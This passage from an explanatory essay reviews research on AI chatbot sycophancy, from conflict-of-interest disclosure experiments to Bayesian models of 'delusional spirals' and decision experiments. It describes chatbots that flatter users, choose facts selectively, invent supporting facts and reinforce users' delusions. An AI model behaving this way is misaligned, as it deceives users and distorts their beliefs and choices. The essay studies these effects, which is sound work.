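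The second experiment had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four houses near the university. Advisors again had better information, including the prices of comparable homes. The biased advisors either did not disclose their incentive or had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

| | Advisor rewarded for accuracy | Advisor rewarded for high answers, undisclosed | Advisor rewarded for high answers, disclosed |
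|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: average answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Houses: average suggestion | $204,500 | $236,100 | $255,400 |
| Houses: average answer | $203,100 | $221,200 | $229,600 |

(For the houses, the first column combines the groups with and without disclosure, which hardly differed.)

Estimators who knew about the bias discounted more of the exaggeration than those who didn't, but about half of it still ended up in their answers. With the coins, biased advisors who disclosed their incentive suggested $7.68 more on average than unbiased ones, and the estimators' answers were $3.93 higher, which is 51% of the exaggeration. With the houses, the share was 52%. When the bias was undisclosed, the share was 71% with the coins and 57% with the houses.

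Disclosure also made the advice worse. With the coins, biased advisors inflated their suggestions by an average of $3.32 over their own private estimates when the estimator didn't know about their incentive, and by $7.10 when the estimator did. Cain suggests that advisors may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, and that they may have raised their numbers to offset the scepticism they expected.

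People tend to underestimate what a jar of coins is worth, so the most inflated advice brought the average answer to $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. But individual answers were off by an average of $6.69, compared with $5.14 without disclosure, apparently because they varied more. The results for houses, which people could judge better, were clearer. Estimators earned an average of $1.86 per house with an unbiased advisor, $1.37 with a biased one and $0.87 with a biased one who had disclosed the bias.

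People may have corrected only half of the bias because of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards any number a person has just considered. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. Their estimates still drifted towards it, and the warnings made no reliable difference.

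Alternatively, the estimators may have done their best with what they knew. They knew from the note which way the advisor was biased, but they had to guess by how much. Cain adds that people usually imagine biased advice as deliberate lying, although much of it is unconscious, so they may correct too little when the advisor seems sincere. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose.

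With chatbots, the risk that users discount flattery too little is more worrying than the risk that warnings lead to more exaggeration. A warning banner above the chat window doesn't make the chatbot exaggerate more, but users still have to guess how much of its praise to ignore. They do seem to discount it too little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot without reliably weakening its effect on them.

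Estimators, however, had good reason to listen to their advisors, who might exaggerate but knew more than they did. A flatterer that praises nearly everything offers almost no information, so ignoring it completely is reasonable, and perhaps easier than discounting its praise by the right amount.

### When the same advisor returns

Most of these studies cover a single encounter. The house experiment is the most useful exception, because each estimator kept the same advisor for all four houses. Before the third and fourth houses, each estimator learned the previous house's sale price, so she could compare two of her advisor's suggestions with the real prices before giving her last answer.

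Cain found no reliable change in how far people overestimated the prices. Estimators in the coin experiment, who had a random advisor each time, showed no sign of learning either. They earned $1.35 per round in the three rounds with feedback and $1.64 in the three without, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is a problem for the optimistic view, but a smaller one than it looks, because the estimators had only two prices to learn from. Even unbiased advisors overestimated these houses by about $14,000 on average, so one inflated suggestion was weak evidence of bias. The estimators also had to work out how much to subtract, while the writer in the earlier calculation only had to work out which of two known advisors she had. The advisors received feedback too, and could have used it to mislead more effectively. Cain suggests that more rounds might have taught people how much the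 advice was affecting them.

Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a longer version with 72 people and 29 rounds. Clients used star ratings from earlier clients to choose between two advisors, then chose between two jars of coins that only the advisors could see. An advisor earned 75 cents for each client and another 50 cents if the client picked a particular jar. Afterwards the client learned what the chosen jar was worth and roughly what the other was worth.

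When clients didn't know about the bonus, advisors showed no sign of favouring the jar that would earn it. This fits Sobel's idea that a biased advisor may stay honest to protect their reputation. Once the experimenters disclosed the bonus, advisors valued a jar at 52 cents more when it earned them the bonus. Disclosure did not make clients warier. Given the same pair of estimates, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that benefited the advisor, and they rated advisors much the same as before.

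Deck and Tracy suggest that clients may not have fully understood the conflict of interest, or may have wanted to help the advisor earn more. The first explanation applies to chatbots more easily than the second. The clients also gave higher ratings to advisors who had pointed them to the better jar, so advisors had to be accurate to earn a good reputation. That reassuring result may not apply to chatbots at all. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talk to chatbots about their quarrels tend to give higher ratings to flattering ones.

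Practice didn't help, but a second opinion did. According to Deck and Tracy, later experiments in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) found that people do discount a biased advisor when they also hear from a second advisor they know has no conflict of interest. The honest opinion shows them roughly how much to discount the biased advice. A chatbot user could get such an opinion from a blunt friend.

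None of these experiments tested new compliments from the same flatterer day after day, and the theory of dual attitudes doesn't clearly predict their effect. Each compliment might add to the warm reaction, but it would also give the user another chance to notice the flattery and correct for it. People in the coupon experiment went three days without any reminder of their doubts, while someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every day would have no such gap.

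## The view that even a perfectly rational user cannot fully correct for it

The shoppers and estimators in those experiments enjoyed compliments or shifted their estimates towards a number they had just read. Some researchers have used theoretical models to test whether flattery would still do harm without these weaknesses. They imagine a user who has no vanity, makes no arithmetic errors and changes her mind exactly as probability theory requires, and they give her a chatbot that favours whatever she already thinks.

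Researchers call a perfectly rational user Bayesian. When she gets new evidence about a claim, she multiplies her odds that the claim is true by how much likelier that evidence would be if it were true than if it were false. In two models from February 2026, a Bayesian user can still become sure of something false. In one, she trusts the chatbot completely. The other also covers a user who suspects it of flattery.

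### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in the examples a chatbot chooses. A user tells the chatbot her hunch, hoping for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hunch and take its examples from the world as it is. A sycophantic one gives her examples of the kind she would see if the hunch were right, and she treats them as independent evidence.

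Suppose 100 users are trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences. They have all seen 2-4-6, and each thinks it 60% likely that the rule is even numbers rising by two and 40% likely that it is any even numbers. Suppose also that under the second rule, one sequence in ten rises by two by chance. Users voice each guess in proportion to how likely they think it is, so 60 say "rising by two" and 40 say "any even numbers".

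The sycophantic chatbot now gives each user a sequence that fits her guess. All 60 users in the first group get one that rises by two, as do 4 of the other 40 by chance. The remaining 36 get one that doesn't. The 64 users who saw a rising sequence become 94% confident that the rule is "rising by two", and the other 36 rule it out. The average confidence across all 100 users is still 60% (64 × 94% ÷ 100).

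Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a rule h before she sees the example, and p(d|h) for the chance of example d if h is right. Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

new belief in h = p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the overall chance she gives to seeing d, which is the sum of p(d|h) × p(h) over all the rules she is considering. It is also the chance that the chatbot actually produces d, because the chatbot picks its example from the rule she names, and she names each rule with probability p(h). Her average new belief is the sum of each possible new belief multiplied by p(d). The two p(d)s cancel, leaving the sum of p(d|h) × p(h) over all examples. The chances p(d|h) add up to 1, so the sum is p(h), the belief she started with.

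This calculation doesn't depend on the real rule. If the real rule is "any even numbers", an honest chatbot would show 90 of the 100 users a sequence that refutes "rising by two", while the sycophantic one shows it to 36. After a second round with the sycophantic chatbot, about 60 users are more than 99% sure of "rising by two" and about 40 are sure of the alternative, whatever the real rule is. Nearly everyone has become certain, but the average belief hasn't changed.

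The average stays the same only if users voice their guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If each user named the rule she thought most likely, all 100 would say "rising by two", see a rising sequence and become 94% confident. Naming the most likely rule seems a more natural way to talk to a chatbot, and it makes the effect of sycophancy worse.

But the user in this analysis doesn't know that the chatbot chooses every sequence to fit her guess. If she did, she would learn nothing from the sequence and stay at 60%. The analysis therefore explains how flattery can mislead a rational user who trusts the chatbot, but it doesn't cover a user who distrusts it.

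### A number game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online, showed them 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Different groups had chatbots with different instructions:

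| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with its default behaviour | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as people with the default chatbot. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points among people with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points among those whose chatbot was designed to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell by 56.8 points.

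The comparison between confirming and disconfirming sequences is less clear. Disconfirming sequences lowered confidence by 20.6 points, but the difference in how often people discovered the rule (14.1% against 8.4%) could be due to chance. Perhaps a sequence such as 2-8-14, which refutes "rising by two", leads people to another wrong rule, such as "rising in equal steps".

The chatbot that praised everyone did no worse than the default one, and possibly better, so compliments don't seem to have been the main obstacle. The choice of examples mattered more. A user could ignore every compliment and still see only examples that fitted her guess.

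In the random group, 16.1% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences. If confused participants were the most likely to leave, the random group's results would look too good. But even if 16.1% of the group also gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

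The game took about five minutes and the stakes were low. Participants gave their final confidence rating after only two sequences from the chatbot, and nobody had told them that it might favour their guesses. They had almost no chance to learn to discount what it gave them.

### Twelve facts from even odds to certainty

The other model covers both trusting and suspicious users. Its creators are Kartik Chandra, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Joshua Tenenbaum, of MIT and the University of Washington. In the example they use, which the advertising trade site PPC Land describes, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulated world they are. She starts at 50%, and each round of her conversation with the chatbot has four steps:

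1. She states an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" as often as she believes each.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts.
3. It reports one fact to her.
4. She updates her belief.

Each fact is only weak evidence. A fact points towards safety 60% of the time if vaccines are safe and 40% of the time if they are dangerous, so one that points towards danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe.

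The sycophancy rate, π, is the share of rounds in which the chatbot flatters the user. In those rounds it reports whatever will make her most confident in the opinion she has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. In the other rounds it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.

Chandra and colleagues call a user naive if she takes every report as honest. She multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time, and facts on opposite sides cancel out, so her belief depends only on how far one side is ahead:

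| Lead of "dangerous" facts over "safe" ones | Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 11 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

The researchers call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false view at any point in 100 rounds. To get there, she must hear at least twelve more facts favouring the false view than favouring the truth. This rarely happens with an honest chatbot, because most facts favour the truth. Even if the conversation never ended, the chance of the false side ever getting twelve ahead would be (2/3)¹², or 0.8%.

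A chatbot that always flatters gives the user no information about vaccines. If she says "dangerous" first, it offers a fact that supports this, which makes her more likely to say "dangerous" again. About half of these users become certain of the truth and half of the falsehood. The researchers also simulated 10,000 conversations at each of several intermediate sycophancy rates (π). Even when π was only 0.1, users became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than with an honest chatbot.

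Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts just as often but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer people at every sycophancy rate above zero. Part of the harm therefore comes from the agreement itself, because each invented fact builds on the last one.

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model independently and got very similar results for naive users. When π was 0.8, 44.5% of these users became certain of the falsehood in 50-round conversations.

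### The user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her but not how often. At first, she treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot.

Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees. She knows that a flatterer would have agreed anyway, so her belief that they are dangerous rises only from 50% to 53%, compared with 60% for a naive user. Her estimate of π rises from 50% to 56%. She would have learned more if the chatbot had contradicted her, because a chatbot that can invent facts never needs to contradict anyone when it is flattering. The contradiction must therefore come from an honest round, so she would give it full weight, moving to 60% confidence that vaccines are safe and lowering her estimate of π to 33%.

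If she says "dangerous" twelve times and the chatbot agrees every time, she ends up just under 60% confident, while the naive user would be at 99.2%. However long this went on, she would never pass 60%, because each further agreement is better evidence of flattery than of danger. This is very nearly the discounting that optimists hope for.

Now suppose that on four of the twelve occasions the user says "safe" and the chatbot replies with a fact that points to danger. The other eight times she says "dangerous" and it agrees. The twelve facts favour danger exactly as before, and the naive user again reaches 99.2%, but the informed user now reaches 96%. The four contradictions are honest but happen to point the wrong way. The informed user also infers from them that the chatbot isn't much of a flatterer, so she gives its eight agreements more weight.

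The simulations show the same pattern on a larger scale. On average, informed users learn roughly how sycophantic their chatbot is. If it flatters most of the time, they come to ignore it and stay near 50%. False certainty is significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but declines once π reaches 0.6, because such frequent agreement reveals the flattery. Occasional flattery is more dangerous to an informed user than constant flattery, because the chatbot's honest rounds lead the user to trust it, as the enemy's small truths do in Sobel's game.

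### Flattery without lies

People can mislead each other with true facts, so stopping chatbots from inventing facts may not be enough. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot of this kind. It still looks up two facts, but when it flatters it can only choose between them. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point to safety, so it supports her 64% of the time. An honest chatbot would do so 40% of the time.

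That is enough to trap some naive users. With an honest chatbot, 60% of the facts she hears support the truth, whatever she thinks. With one that always flatters but never lies, the share depends on what she says, which reflects what she already believes. Once she is more than 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, most of the facts she hears will support that belief. Three misleading facts in a row at the start of a conversation would raise her confidence to 77%. Restricting the chatbot to true facts still helps naive users a good deal, because many of them never become that confident.

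Informed users, however, find selective truths harder to detect than inventions. A chatbot that invents facts agrees with the user in every round in which it flatters, while an honest one agrees about half the time, so a run of agreement soon looks suspicious. A chatbot that selects true facts agrees 84% of the time when the user is right and 64% when she is wrong, much closer to how an honest one behaves. She also can no longer treat a contradiction as proof of honesty, because a selective chatbot has to contradict her when both of its facts go against her.

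She can't simply ignore its reports either, because they contain real information. Agreement from a selective flatterer is 84/64, or about 1.3, times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong. For honest agreement the ratio is 1.5, so the flatterer's agreement deserves somewhat less weight. But if the chatbot had ten facts to choose from, it could find one to support almost any opinion, and the ratio would be only 1.006. The user in the model knows that the chatbot had two facts, whereas someone who asks a real chatbot whether her business idea will work doesn't know how many discouraging facts it left out.

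When informed users talked to the selective chatbot, false certainty was significantly above the honest baseline for every π from 0.2 upwards. The selective chatbot misled them more often than the inventing one did, the reverse of the result for naive users. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selection is harder to detect statistically. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths' game, the sequences that confirmed people's guesses were also valid examples of the real rule.

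### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in a well-known economic model from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In the model, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

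Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best design incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and understands everything the prosecutor has done.

The judge's average belief doesn't change. She thinks 60 of the 100 defendants are 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are certainly innocent, which averages out to the original 30%. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision depends on whether her belief reaches a threshold. A chatbot could influence an informed user in the same way if she will publish her novel whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be good.

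But the comparison shows how limited this kind of influence is. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and she would be right 70 times out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times. He has changed her decisions without making them less accurate, and she isn't overconfident about any defendant. She also knows how often his tests incriminate the innocent, whereas a chatbot user has to work out the sycophancy rate as she goes along.

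### How much protection knowledge gives

The strongest evidence against this view comes from the simulations used to support it. According to PPC Land, the scale on Chandra and colleagues' chart of false certainty runs to 60% for naive users but only 1.5% for informed ones. Suspecting flattery removes most of the danger, and the argument concerns the risk that remains.

Probability theory guarantees that flattery can only rarely leave the informed user confident of a falsehood. A well-calibrated person who is 99% sure will be wrong about one time in a hundred, and the informed user is well calibrated because in the model she has a correct description of how the chatbot works. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible at the start, she cannot become 99% sure of a falsehood in more than one conversation in 99. The same limit would apply if she were consulting an honest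 but fallible source. She can't fully correct for flattery, but anyone who relies on uncertain evidence will sometimes be wrong, and flattery makes such errors somewhat more common at certain values of π.

Chandra and colleagues point out that small risks still matter when a billion people use chatbots. But the size of the risk depends on π, the rate of sycophancy, which they cite other researchers as measuring at 50% to 70% across leading models in 2025. At 60% or 70%, an informed user would face little extra danger from a chatbot that invents facts, but still some from one that selects which facts to present.

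Informed users did even better in Konigsberg's version, where fewer than 0.2% became certain of the falsehood at any sycophancy rate. But his conversations were half as long as those of Chandra and colleagues, and he ran only 800 to 1,500 for each rate, too few to detect the small differences they found.

He then had each simulated user talk to a friend for ten rounds, and the user's suspicion seemed to help the friend very little. When the chatbot always flattered, friends of naive users ended up 11.4 percentage points further from the truth than if the chatbot had been honest, and friends of informed users ended up 9.8 points further. Konigsberg concludes that vigilant users protect themselves but not others, because their moderate-sounding opinions don't make anyone suspicious.

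A simpler explanation is that an informed user who has recognised a constant flatterer stays near 50%, so she has almost nothing useful to tell her friend. The friend misses out on what an honest chatbot would have taught them both, which is different from picking up a false belief. The friend's wariness can't explain the result, because the friends in the simulation believe whatever anyone tells them.

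The numbers also depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily. If the user starts out 90% confident that vaccines are safe, misleading facts must outnumber the others by seventeen before she is 99% sure of the opposite, and the chance of that with an honest chatbot is about 0.1%. If she starts at 50% and each fact is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3 instead of 1.5, a margin of five is enough. The researchers report that raising her initial confidence in the truth lowers the rates of false certainty but leaves the comparisons between chatbots much the same. The model is therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how many people flattery will mislead.

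It also leaves out every source of evidence except the chatbot. Real users can read a leaflet or ask a doctor, though this helps less if they trust the chatbot completely. Suppose a naive user is 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and she gets one honest fact from elsewhere for every reply from a chatbot that always flatters her. Over 100 rounds, the outside facts would favour the truth by about 60 to 40. But if she kept voicing that opinion 90% of the time, the chatbot's replies would favour the falsehood by 90 to 10, so on balance she would grow more convinced of it. An informed user who had stopped listening to the chatbot could learn the truth from the same outside facts.

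A later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), does include how genuine a user's sources are, as well as her biases and her love of flattery. In this model, her opinion can settle into one of two states, one of them delusional, and flattery amplifies her initial belief beyond a critical threshold.

Real users also have options that the user in Chandra and colleagues' model lacks. The model's user has to state an opinion in every round, but a real person can ask a question without revealing what she thinks, which leaves a flatterer with nothing to agree with. She can also argue one side and then the other to see whether the chatbot agrees with both. If she switched sides each round for four rounds, an honest chatbot with the model's settings would agree with all four opinions only about 6% of the time, while a constant flatterer that invents facts would do so every time.

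In other respects the model's user is far more capable than a real person. She knows how strong each fact is and exactly how a flatterer chooses its replies, and she never forgets that she might be talking to one. Chandra and colleagues intend her as an upper limit on how well people could do. Someone who reads a warning label knows much less, which may be one reason the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did so little to protect people. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* makes the related point that a model with an idealised user and a yes-or-no question can't show how often real people spiral.

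Some experiments have tested how well people handle the kind of evidence a selective flatterer gives. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, asked people to guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions. People often learn a lot from a few clues by assuming that an informant means to help. But when the clues are random or deliberately misleading, the study found limits to how well people reason, which the informed user does not have.

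The most direct evidence about spirals in real conversations comes from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from these logs, using an AI classifier to mark each message that endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which chatbots and users influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which chatbots echoed users' delusions without influencing the users.

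A delusional message from a user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and became the stronger of the two after about two turns. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot lacks this influence because it responds only to what the user has just said. A real chatbot might keep supporting a delusion after its user had begun to express doubts.

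These results are consistent with a feedback loop, but they can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Most of the 19 people came from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and something outside the conversations could have influenced what both the users and the chatbots said. As Mehta and colleagues note, an experiment that deliberately exposed people to such chatbots would be unethical.

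The logs also don't separate users who suspected flattery from those who didn't, so the only evidence on that comes from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic and continued to spiral anyway. Unlike them, the informed user is suspicious from the first message. By the time a real person begins to suspect flattery, the chatbot may already have made him confident, and he would have to discount weeks of conversation that he had taken at face value.

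## The view that AI flattery distorts few decisions

Unlike the delusions in those chat logs, most questions people bring to a chatbot are ordinary ones, such as how much to save or whether to take on extra work. The best case that flattery distorts few of these decisions comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, two economists at Carnegie Mellon University. They accept that chatbots flatter people and that the flattery has some influence. But chatbots also bring up points people had overlooked, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment this usually mattered more. If that holds generally, users have less to discount than the other three views suggest.

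### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. In one, people split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock-market fund. In others, they estimated a tax bill, decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or chose how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30. The set came from an earlier study, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks to suit a conclusion.

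After reading about a decision, participants said which of two ways they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Chance then determined what they did next:

- They made their decision without any chat.
- They chatted with a baseline chatbot, whose instructions imitated products like ChatGPT.
- They chatted with a more sycophantic chatbot, which had one extra instruction, to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

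Each chat lasted two and a half to four minutes. The suggested opening message mentioned the participant's leaning, so the chatbot could agree with it from the start.

Both chatbots were sycophantic. The researchers had another AI, Claude Sonnet 4, identify the arguments in each conversation, and they checked a sample of its work against human ratings. On average, 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

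Two of the published transcripts illustrate the difference. In this task, three strangers with $3 each decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 20% before they split it equally. One participant was leaning towards giving little. The baseline chatbot called this tempting but pointed out that everyone would end up with less if all three did it, and that they would get $3.60 each if they all put in everything. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot called their past experience of ungenerous people "a valuable guide".

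### Choices that moved closer together

If flattery distorts decisions, it should push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured "polarization", the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. If people who lean towards generosity send the stranger $2 on average and the rest send $1, the gap is $1. It would grow to $1.40 if chatting with a flatterer moved those averages to $2.20 and $0.80, and shrink to $0.80 if it moved them to $1.90 and $1.10.

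To combine the tasks, the researchers measured each gap in standard deviations, which express it relative to how much people's choices in that task usually vary:

| | Gap between the two groups | Change from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Baseline chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what people already wanted to do. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was roughly the same as with no advice.

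Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% thought a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% expected it to narrow the gap by as much as it did.

The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. There was good statistical evidence that it grew in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. But three yes-or-no tasks exaggerate the overall result. Someone who leans towards yes can only stay there or switch to no, so even random wavering brings the two groups' answers closer together. When the researchers used people's confidence in those choices instead of the choices themselves, the narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13.

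People seem to have learned something useful from the baseline chatbot. In the seven tasks that had a right answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after using it than after no chat. The narrower gap alone wouldn't show this, because the gap would also shrink if a chatbot drew everyone towards its own mistaken opinion.

Participants were still susceptible to flattery. The two chatbots differed by a single instruction, which removed most of the narrowing. The arguments seem to have mattered more than the compliments, since the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted people's choices best and flattering language predicted them least. This fits the number game, in which a chatbot's choice of examples did more harm than its praise.

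### Do frequent users discount more?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants may have known to discount a chatbot's politeness, as an employer discounts top grades from a school that gives them to everyone. If people learn this from experience, frequent users should be best at it.

At first sight, people appear to learn to discount flattery from AI advisors. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the other 481. If the groups did not really differ, a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.02).

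But this correlation can't show that experience made the difference. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, but participants had decided for themselves how often to use AI in daily life. People who get good advice from chatbots have more reason to keep using them than people who get misled. Frequent users also rated the conversations considerably more useful and enjoyable, so they may pay more attention to what a chatbot tells them.

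The more sycophantic chatbot helps tell these explanations apart. People who had learned to discount flattery should have resisted it better than others, whereas people who just paid more attention to chatbots should have lost more of the benefit when the advice became more flattering.

| Change in the gap from no chat | Used AI at least weekly | Used AI less often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chatbot | −0.26 | −0.10 |
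| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The extra flattery apparently influenced frequent users more than others, widening the gap by 0.23 among frequent users and 0.06 among the rest. These estimates are too noisy to be conclusive, but they are more consistent with frequent users paying more attention than with their being better at discounting flattery.

Another comparison gives the optimistic view more support. Among the 834 participants who said they used AI for personal advice, even the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap, by 0.11. Among the rest, it widened the gap by 0.07, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Those who used AI for personal advice have probably had the most practice with flattery about their own lives. But they too chose how to use AI, so practice may not explain the difference. The researchers also compared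 participants in several ways, which makes it more likely that a striking result would appear by chance.

The baseline chatbot drew participants away from their leaning about as much whether or not they had named sycophancy as a drawback of AI. Those who had named it may have done slightly better with the more sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.06).

People also didn't clearly learn to discount flattery during the experiment. The more sycophantic chatbot had no effect on the gap in the first five tasks and narrowed it by 0.07 in the last five, a change that could easily be due to chance. But participants had only six or seven chats in about an hour, with a mixture of chatbots, so they had little opportunity to get to know any one of them.

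### Whether the market will supply more flattery

Even if today's chatbots do little damage, companies could make them more flattering to attract users. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore asked participants to rate each conversation without telling them which chatbot they had used. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance.

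These differences are tiny, but they give companies no reason to add flattery. They also don't contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred a flattering chatbot to a disapproving one, since people may like some flattery without wanting more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots already flatter users about as much as users want.

The researchers also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less so than its more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the rise could be due to chance. Even if the rise is real, the average model would take about ten years at that rate to match the more sycophantic chatbot.

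This comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, and it stops in spring 2026. It also shows what companies had chosen to build, not what they could build. Half of the chats in the main experiment used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. By default, GPT-5.2 was at least as helpful as GPT-4o. When the researchers added an instruction to build confidence, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.12, but GPT-5.2 did not narrow it at all.

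### Advice about a lottery prize

Another experiment found little effect on what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

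The AI affirmed what people wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Participants noticed that the AI was more agreeable but also rated it much more trustworthy and convincing. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. AI advice could have cut donations by about £10, raised them by about £1, or had any effect in between, and a £10 cut would be a third of the average gift. The researchers calculated that the results were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one. The study therefore rules out a large rise in donations but not a sizeable fall.

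The study by Maier and colleagues also suggests why sycophantic advice may change little. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 from human advisors. The researchers think it adjusted to each person's point of view. Advice that follows people's wishes will rarely change their decisions, but it also gives them little they didn't already have. The user in the drafts example had the same problem, since even perfect discounting left her no better informed.

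### Why other studies find harm

Researchers disagree partly because they compare flattering chatbots with different things. Comparing one with no chat shows whether people would be better off not asking. Comparing it with a neutral AI, which takes no side, better shows the effect of the flattery itself. If the comparison is with a challenging AI, which questions the user, the measured difference also includes the effect of the challenge.

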